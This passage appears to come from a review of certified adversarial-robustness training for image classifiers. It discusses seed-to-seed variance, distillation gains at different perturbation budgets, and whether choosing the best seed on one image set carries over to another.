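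De Palma's six runs per method show a real gain in certified accuracy from distillation at 2/255, but not at 8/255, where CC-Dist averaged 35.05% and CC-IBP 34.89%. Distillation did raise clean accuracy at 8/255 by about one point. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds and found that some were no longer on the Pareto front. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they treat only larger differences as significant.

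Le and Cao support their broader criticism of the field by listing 11 papers that report improvements of at most 9.85 points without confidence intervals. Some of these improvements are large compared with the variation in certified training. For example, the improved distance net leads by 4.64 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is more than seven times the largest standard deviation in the table for this budget. If distance nets vary about as much as the networks in the table, this lead is very unlikely to be chance.

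Le and Cao also tested whether the seeds that gave the highest certified accuracy on some images also did so on others. They split their 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' certified accuracy on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so the better seeds had produced networks that were consistently easier to certify. On images of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Choosing the best seed on one set of images may therefore bring little benefit on another.
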